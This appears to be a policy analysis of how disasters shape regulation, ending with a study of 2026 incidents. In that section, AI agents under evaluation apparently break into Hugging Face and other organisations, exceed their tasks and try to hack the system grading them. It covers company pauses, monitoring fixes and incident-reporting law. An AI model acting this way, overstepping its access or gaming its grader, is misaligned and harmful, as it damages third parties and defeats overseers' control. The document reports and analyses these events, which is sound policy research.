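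Governments could agree so quickly because the convention required them only to report accidents. They adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties for unsafe plants. Chernobyl's last working reactor ran until 2000.

### Which disasters change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The term comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. Kingdon argued that policy can change when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the political mood favours it. A disaster provides the first of these conditions but not necessarily the others.

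The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 covered part of the Alaskan coast in oil, public anger ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over a law on oil spills. Birkland concluded that Three Mile Island had less concrete political results because its effects were intangible and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. His conclusion is about politics, so it is compatible with the NRC's account of sweeping change at the plants. A regulator with enough power can learn from an accident even when politicians are deadlocked.

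Drawing attention to a risk is usually easier than acting on it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then mobilise, some to widen the debate and others to contain it.

New policy is much less certain. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and reports that many disasters never lead governments to seriously explore new measures. A single event usually doesn't create an opportunity for reform, which more often comes after repeated experience of the same problem. Sudden, severe events have more influence, but the result also depends on how people explain the causes and which institutions are responsible. School shootings in the United States receive great attention but don't often change the law, because each side uses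 the attention to promote its own account of the problem. Even a new law may do little more than send extra money to existing programmes.

No one can tell in advance which disasters will matter, so Birkland's (2019) working paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* calls an event only a "potential" focusing event until its effects are visible, and suggests looking for them over the two years after the event. This makes it hard to say how often disasters lead to change in general, since the answer also depends on which disasters researchers count, how long they wait and whether they accept extra spending as a change.

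The paper also revises Birkland's earlier view that disasters teach people about the real problem. He now argues that a large disaster becomes a symbol that each group can interpret to suit its aims. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't create a new policy by itself. Reformers have to link their solution to it quickly. Opponents gain from delay, because alarm fades as people notice what a solution would cost.

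Elixir Sulfanilamide and the *Exxon Valdez* fit this account well. In both cases, reformers had spent years on legislation before the disaster helped them pass it. People who expect a warning to produce good AI law therefore also need to consider who will have drafted that law before the warning comes.

### Covid-19 and the limits of harm

The Covid-19 pandemic caused the greatest harm in the table but led to one of the weakest preventive responses. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pandemic also drew attention from the press and Congress. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often several infectious diseases were mentioned in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* between 1995 and 2020. Covid-19 and SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, were the only ones whose case numbers had a statistically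 significant effect on mentions in both.

By the third quarter of 2020, Congress had passed 11 laws in response to Covid-19, including a $2 trillion relief package. These laws paid for tests, medical care, business loans and unemployment benefits. Congress also learned from its mistakes, relaxing the loan rules after small businesses complained. But none of the 11 laws changed existing policies and institutions to prevent another pandemic.

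DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Experts had expected a pandemic, officials knew about the virus weeks or months before the public did, and the harm spread everywhere instead of striking one place. The pandemic also lasted so long that governments had to keep providing relief, which left less room for learning. Congress worked partly by video and lost many of the informal meetings in which its members exchange ideas.

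A 2021 forecast that Congress would probably reform the public health system once the pandemic receded has held up poorly. A law passed in December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but in September 2023 Congress let parts of the country's main preparedness law lapse. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers had produced quickly in 2020.

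Other governments did somewhat more through the WHO. They revised its binding health regulations in 2024, and in May 2025 they adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of negotiation. However, they postponed the hardest question, which was how countries should share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. No country could ratify the agreement until an annex on that question was finished. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

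The legal scholar Noam Kolt says people, including lawmakers, systematically overlook rare, extreme events, and he cites Covid-19 as an example of the harm this does. This tendency may explain why governments were unprepared in 2019, but not why they did so little afterwards, when a pandemic was no longer hypothetical. Anger over lockdowns and vaccines is probably a better explanation. If so, a disaster can leave people less willing to support the measures that would prevent the next one.

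### Action before a disaster

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. In the upper atmosphere, sunlight releases chlorine from the gases, and the chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but a March 1985 treaty committed countries only to research and cooperation, without requiring them to cut CFCs.

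Two months after that treaty, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs in a little over a decade. Some of the strongest evidence that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss came after the signing, so governments acted without full proof, but they had a visible sign of damage. The ozone "hole" worked somewhat like a focusing event, though it had not caused a disaster.

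The economics also helped. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it had a good chance of selling the substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Members could also tighten its limits on CFCs without negotiating a new treaty, and by 1992 they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996.

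The first binding international cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came 13 years after the warning. This was soon enough because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer can repair itself, though scientists don't expect the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state until about 2066.

Molecular biologists acted earlier still, before they had any evidence of harm. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria that carried genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. For some experiments,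 researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The threat of losing a grant was effective because few biologists could work without public money. The pause had also been easy to accept because it was short and no company yet had a product to sell.

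Even under these conditions, restraint had limits. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to private laboratories but passed none. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, after years of experiments had caused no known harm. Nobody can say for certain whether the precautions prevented an accident or the danger was always small.

### Problems in applying these cases to AI

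*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars routinely say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But starting with famous laws and looking for a disaster behind each one will turn up many cases that fit this pattern and miss the disasters that changed nothing.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 disasters lead to major laws, and that historians write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Their readers would see reform follow 10 of 15 disasters, or 67%, although the true rate is 10%. Researchers can reduce this bias by listing the disasters first and then checking what followed, as Birkland did when he gathered data on the deaths, damage and attention associated with different events.

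A different bias arises with dangers that could kill everyone, because people can only study the ones they survived. Imagine many worlds that each develop a dangerous technology. Half get a clear warning first, and 90% of those survive. The other half get no warning, and only 10% survive. Among the surviving worlds, 90% will have had a warning. Their historians might conclude that dangerous technologies nearly always give warnings, even though only half did.

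This second bias barely affects the history of drugs and reactors, because neither could have caused human extinction. That history is good evidence about how societies learn from recoverable harm, but much weaker evidence about whether a smaller disaster will come before an unrecoverable one.

AI also changes faster than the older technologies did. The poison in the elixir was as dangerous in 1938 as it had been in 1937. Ten years after Three Mile Island, the NRC could still apply lessons from the accident to reactors of much the same design. METR's data on recent models suggest that the length of task AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow fourfold in the eight months it took to pass the 1938 drug law, and 64-fold in the two years over which Birkland looks for a disaster's effects.

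The remedies that worked for earlier technologies may also be unavailable for AI. Inspectors recovered nearly 98% of the elixir, but they could not have done so if anyone could have copied it for free, as anyone can copy the weights of an open model. The NRC could order changes at every American reactor because it already licensed them all. An AI regulator without that power would first have to get it from a legislature.

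Some parts of the history are more encouraging. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, just as a few made most CFCs, so governments have a manageable number to regulate. Research on disasters also suggests that repeated events matter more than a single shock, and AI incidents now happen often enough to provide them. But unlike CFC makers, AI companies can't expect to find a harmless substitute for their main product, and limits on their best models could cost them much of their future revenue.

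### Alarm before the first nuclear explosion

Governments sometimes act on a warning before a disaster, and nuclear weapons are the best example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt took this theoretical argument seriously and set up an advisory committee in October, almost six years before anyone exploded such a bomb.

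But Roosevelt's government responded by building the atomic bomb. It mainly feared that Germany would build one first. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. The United States suggested that an international authority control the most dangerous nuclear materials and plants, and offered to give up its own bombs once that system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy existing bombs first. Each proposal would have required one side to accept a period of weakness and trust the other, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

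The first major limits came much later and covered much less. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, the two countries and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped limit the number of nuclear powers but let five countries keep their weapons. The world's stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000 warheads. It has since fallen to about 12,000, held by nine countries. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

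Nuclear history suggests that leaders can recognise an extreme danger without a disaster, but it gives much less reason to expect them to stop developing the technology. The fact that there has been no nuclear war since 1945 is also weaker evidence that the weapons were well controlled than it seems, because a large enough war might have left no survivors to record it.

When governments accepted limits on nuclear weapons, they could often check whether other countries were complying. Explosions in the atmosphere leave radioactive traces that other countries can detect, and satellites can photograph missile silos. An AI company can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre, so a similar agreement on AI would need new ways to find out what is running there.

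## What followed the AI warnings of 2023 to 2026

The AI warnings of 2023 to 2026 are a natural test of whether people change course when they see signs of danger. Unlike the elixir or Chernobyl, the AI intrusions of 2026 apparently did not kill or injure anyone. They are good evidence of how governments and companies respond to early signs, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a disaster.

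### Action before harm, and its partial reversal

In 2023 governments acted before AI had done serious damage. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Two days later Britain opened an AI summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

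Much of this did not last. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill on expensive AI models. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Models had become much more capable in the meantime.

AI companies changed their position as well. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) recall in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that the companies insisted throughout 2023 that they favoured regulation. By 2025 OpenAI was proposing that any federal requirements be voluntary. Brennan and her co-authors wanted stricter rules and were arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In September Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law than the one he had vetoed, so the reversal went further in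 Washington than in California.

Anthropic's promises also weakened. In 2023 it published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old commitment.

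In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. About six months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training.

### The intrusions of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

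Hugging Face didn't say whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to an evaluation of its own models. In a later account, the company attributed the incident mainly to an internal-only research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face was the main victim of the breach. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on other services. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classifies the breach as direct harm to property. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

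People who studied the incident describe the agents very differently. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to help them pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September essay (2026), describes a fanatically devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. Gwern's point that observers have to infer a warning applies here, because the same behaviour can look like overzealous test-taking or like an early form of something much worse.

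Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. But the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The two groups' 91-page analysis therefore gives independent evidence about the attack, while the account of the earlier signs that OpenAI missed comes mainly from OpenAI.

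Similar cases soon came to light at other companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several:

- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it didn't name. Staff had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.
- On 5 August Meta's Muse model came to public attention for hacking another company during a security test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm running the test.
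- On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test. It did so after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.
- On 28 September the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It noted similarities to earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

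Public testers had the same problem. In ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to a July report cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

Hugging Face noticed its intruder and told the public before OpenAI did. Google's case became public after about four months, and only because a newspaper asked. The number of warnings society receives therefore depends on how often models misbehave and on whether someone is looking for misbehavior and willing to report it.

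### What happened in the first 137 days

The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

| Days | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own models |
| 14 | 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by Claude |
| 33 | 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 41 | 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
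| 46 | 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it had paused some training and testing |
| 48 at most | By 2 September | AI company staff publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 58 | 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises access for outside evaluators |
| 71 | 25 September | The United States announces an AI incident channel and a dialogue with China |
| 74 | 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
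| 75 | 29 September | Six technology executives sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 76 | 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies |
| 102 | 26 October | Anthropic mentions a training delay in its stock market prospectus |
| 137 | 30 November | Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks and proposes a law |

Companies acted before governments did, and every measure in the table that slowed development was voluntary. In early December, bills were circulating in Congress (a later section covers them), but lawmakers had not agreed on the main provisions. Congress is not yet slow by historical standards. The 1938 drug law came about eight months after the elixir deaths, and eight months after Hugging Face's disclosure would be mid-March 2027.

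### How much companies slowed down

OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company had also slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 49 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, AFP reported.

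OpenAI took stronger measures later that month. The Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, whose unauthorised behaviour had worried its researchers. Shelving the model probably cost the company more than the August pause, since it had planned to sell the model in October.

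Anthropic had argued that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate reason to pause, provided it followed its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused some training environments to introduce real-time monitoring and better isolate its models. It also agreed to an independent review by METR.

In mid-August Anthropic was still heavily using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, for coding and other internal work. Axios reports that the company had no plans to release it. Keeping a model private denies it to criminals, but the company can still use it to speed up its own research.

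In the autumn Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. It will now start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

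Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay looks shorter relative to AI progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. The delay also applies to one company's next model, so it doesn't hold back the whole industry by six weeks.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that something moved, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble. But Anthropic kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google didn't slow its releases either,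 if Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is right. That article, on a site that reposts other outlets' material, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Outside evaluators could make such claims easier to check. In September Amodei promised to give a permanent team of evaluators access similar to employees', so they could inspect training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI made a similar promise, and by November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

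Anthropic has also set itself a rule on recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would give people more time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

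### The accord, China and the Federal Trade Commission

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was the most prominent government response in the United States. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and does not rule out later regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

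Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown earlier in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Compared with that refusal, the accord is a small step towards oversight. But it could also make stronger rules less likely. Brennan and colleagues warned in 2025 that weak regulation can legitimise what the industry is already doing.

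The agreement with China is also limited, because it doesn't commit either country to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes it as a hotline for reporting incidents and a basis for further cooperation. When Amodei proposed international coordination earlier that month, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The hotline suggests that governments can agree to exchange information without such a crisis, but not necessarily that they would agree to limits.

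The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection and competition law, and unlike those who wrote the accord, it can compel companies to hand over evidence. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

### Laws already on the way

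Several laws took effect or moved closer to doing so in 2026, but legislators had written most of them before July.

| Law | Start date | State of the law before the July disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Final text complete |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Postponement already under way |

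The EU's postponement became law on 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It shows that an official decision soon after a warning may have nothing to do with it. It would also be a mistake to credit the intrusions with prompting SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

These laws might not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions of an incident. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to produce such deception, and only when the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

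OpenAI's agents got around their controls during a test of hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much their behaviour revealed about catastrophic risk. If the clause applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell California, or 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's final law uses California's definition.

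The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses to find hazards early, and that no equivalent system is widely used for AI.

Other governments were poorly prepared too. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules as of 30 July in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Rules were nearly four times as likely to prohibit a use of AI as to prohibit a capability, so regulators usually can't enforce them until harm has occurred.

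The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Both studies end too soon after the July disclosure to measure its effect on legislation, but researchers could repeat them in 2027 or 2028 to see whether the gaps have closed.

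### Which changes the incidents caused

Some of the pauses were clearly linked to the incidents. OpenAI stopped training after its own agents attacked another company, and Anthropic used its pause to improve the isolation and monitoring that had failed. Without the intrusions, neither company would probably have made these changes when it did.

The staff letter may also have contributed to the pauses. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the wave of incidents prompted the letter, that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and that some people in the industry thought it led directly to the pauses. If they are right, the incidents led to the pauses partly by giving worried employees a reason to speak together. Amodei and OpenAI's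 chief scientist also signed, so staff weren't simply forcing reluctant managers to act.

The cause of Anthropic's wider call for a slowdown is less clear. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) dates the company's first call to 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. Anthropic warned then that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years. In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and drastically faster AI progress since about the summer.

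Amodei also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the November delay. The Hugging Face incident could still have had an indirect effect, since he had already urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. But the delay is weak evidence that companies wait for an accident before slowing down. Anthropic may have wanted to appear responsible because of its flotation, which raised $81 billion in November. However, it also told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, which was unlikely to attract them.

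Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if the agents had stayed inside their tests. Faster AI progress, the stock market flotation and Jacob Coxon's public warning all came within a few months of the intrusions, and any of them might have led to some of the same measures. Comparing companies helps a little. Google's model had also broken into three companies, yet Google seems to have kept up a rapid pace of releases, so an intrusion evidently doesn't lead every company to slow down by the same amount.

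The US responded more strongly to the AI warnings of 2023 than to those of 2026, although the later warnings were more severe. In 2023, governments had little harm to respond to, yet the US response included mandatory reporting. By 2026, there had been real intrusions and models were much more capable, but the main US response was voluntary. Two episodes can't establish a rule, but they suggest that who is in office when a warning arrives matters at least as much as how severe the warning is.

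### The Hugging Face incident as a warning shot

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives eight conditions for a warning shot, and the Hugging Face incident meets some of them much better than others.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour since May |
| Timely | Probably | The agents were not yet able to do catastrophic damage |
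| Visceral | No | Nobody was hurt, and the public services kept their integrity |
| Sudden | Yes | The main attack took place over a weekend |
| Unexpected | Partly | It was new to the public but less so to people at OpenAI |
| Attributed | Yes | Hugging Face blamed an AI agent at once, and OpenAI came forward five days later |
| Backlash | Partly | It strengthened calls for a slowdown, but AI also helped to detect the attack |
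| Response available | Partly | Companies could pause and improve security, but Congress had no agreed bill |

Attribution was much easier than it would be after a pandemic, because Hugging Face could examine its own systems and OpenAI had records of what its agents had done. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly investigators could identify AI's role in an attack by people who wanted to hide it.

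The grade for timing depends on how soon more capable agents arrive. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months similar agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The RAISE Act starts before that period, which runs from March to September 2027, and the EU's postponed duties for high-risk uses start after it. Amodei's estimate is a personal judgment, and society could still recover from the damage he describes.

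The incident changed what some companies did even though it wasn't visceral, which the post gives little reason to expect. But the post was about what it would take to halt frontier development, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has halted theirs. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

### Barnett's forecast so far

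Barnett forecast that the US would adopt requirements for detecting deception by 2035, and no federal law had fulfilled this by early December 2026. Events have partly supported his account of how such rules might come about. A dangerous form of behaviour appeared in weak models before stronger ones could do catastrophic damage with it, and this led Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, to propose mandatory testing. His plan would let regulators block a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it, so the rules would cover models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

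Barnett expected governments to impose such requirements, but most of the action so far has come from companies, which can reverse it whenever they choose. California's SB 53 is the closest existing law to what he predicted, because it explicitly mentions deceptive models. However, it only requires developers to report certain kinds of deception, and a developer that doesn't look for deception may have nothing to report.

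## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe and why they differ

Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from a small fraction of 1% to more than 50%. Some of them are estimating different outcomes, such as human extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity or a permanent loss of human power. But experts also disagree widely about the same outcome by the same date. One reason is that they differ in how well they expect society to respond, so their estimates are partly forecasts of adaptation.

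### Surveys from 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were experts on threats such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on world events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median forecasts for catastrophe and human extinction from any cause by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

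The median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe from AI alone by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

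Researchers answered the next survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The question has no end date and includes outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, so the 10% is not an estimate of extinction this century.

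The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the latest round covered smaller AI disasters, cybercrime and the decline of democracies, as well as the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population. The panel answered in late spring 2026, according to a Bloomberg column that Insider.gr published in Greek. The median expert put the chance of that many deaths at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster's estimates were 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

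| When people answered | Outcome | AI experts or researchers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| June to October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | Not asked |
| December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | Not asked |
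| Late spring 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The figures from 2022 and 2023 are now useful mainly for comparison. Superforecasters' estimate for 2100 has hardly moved since the tournament. Their estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, although only about half as much time remained before 2030. The experts' estimate for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, but this doesn't mean that experts became less worried, because only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022 and the 2026 panel was a different group.

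*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several much higher estimates from people who build or study AI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These people may know more than most about unreleased models, but someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% has less reason to announce it.

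All the surveys in the table predate the break-ins of July 2026, so they can't tell us whether those incidents changed anyone's mind.

### Who answers and what the question says

About nine in ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its latest survey didn't reply. Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. About half of those who estimated the risk put it at 10% or more. The share of all invited researchers who hold that view could range from about 5%, if nobody who ignored the invitation shares it, to about 95%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but the response rate is too low to narrow the range much.

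Survey samples could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it samples.

Selection can have a very large effect on survey results. When researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band. People who attend an event about a danger are more likely to be worried about it already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also notes that its question included the word "unimpeded", which may have led respondents to disregard any government response.

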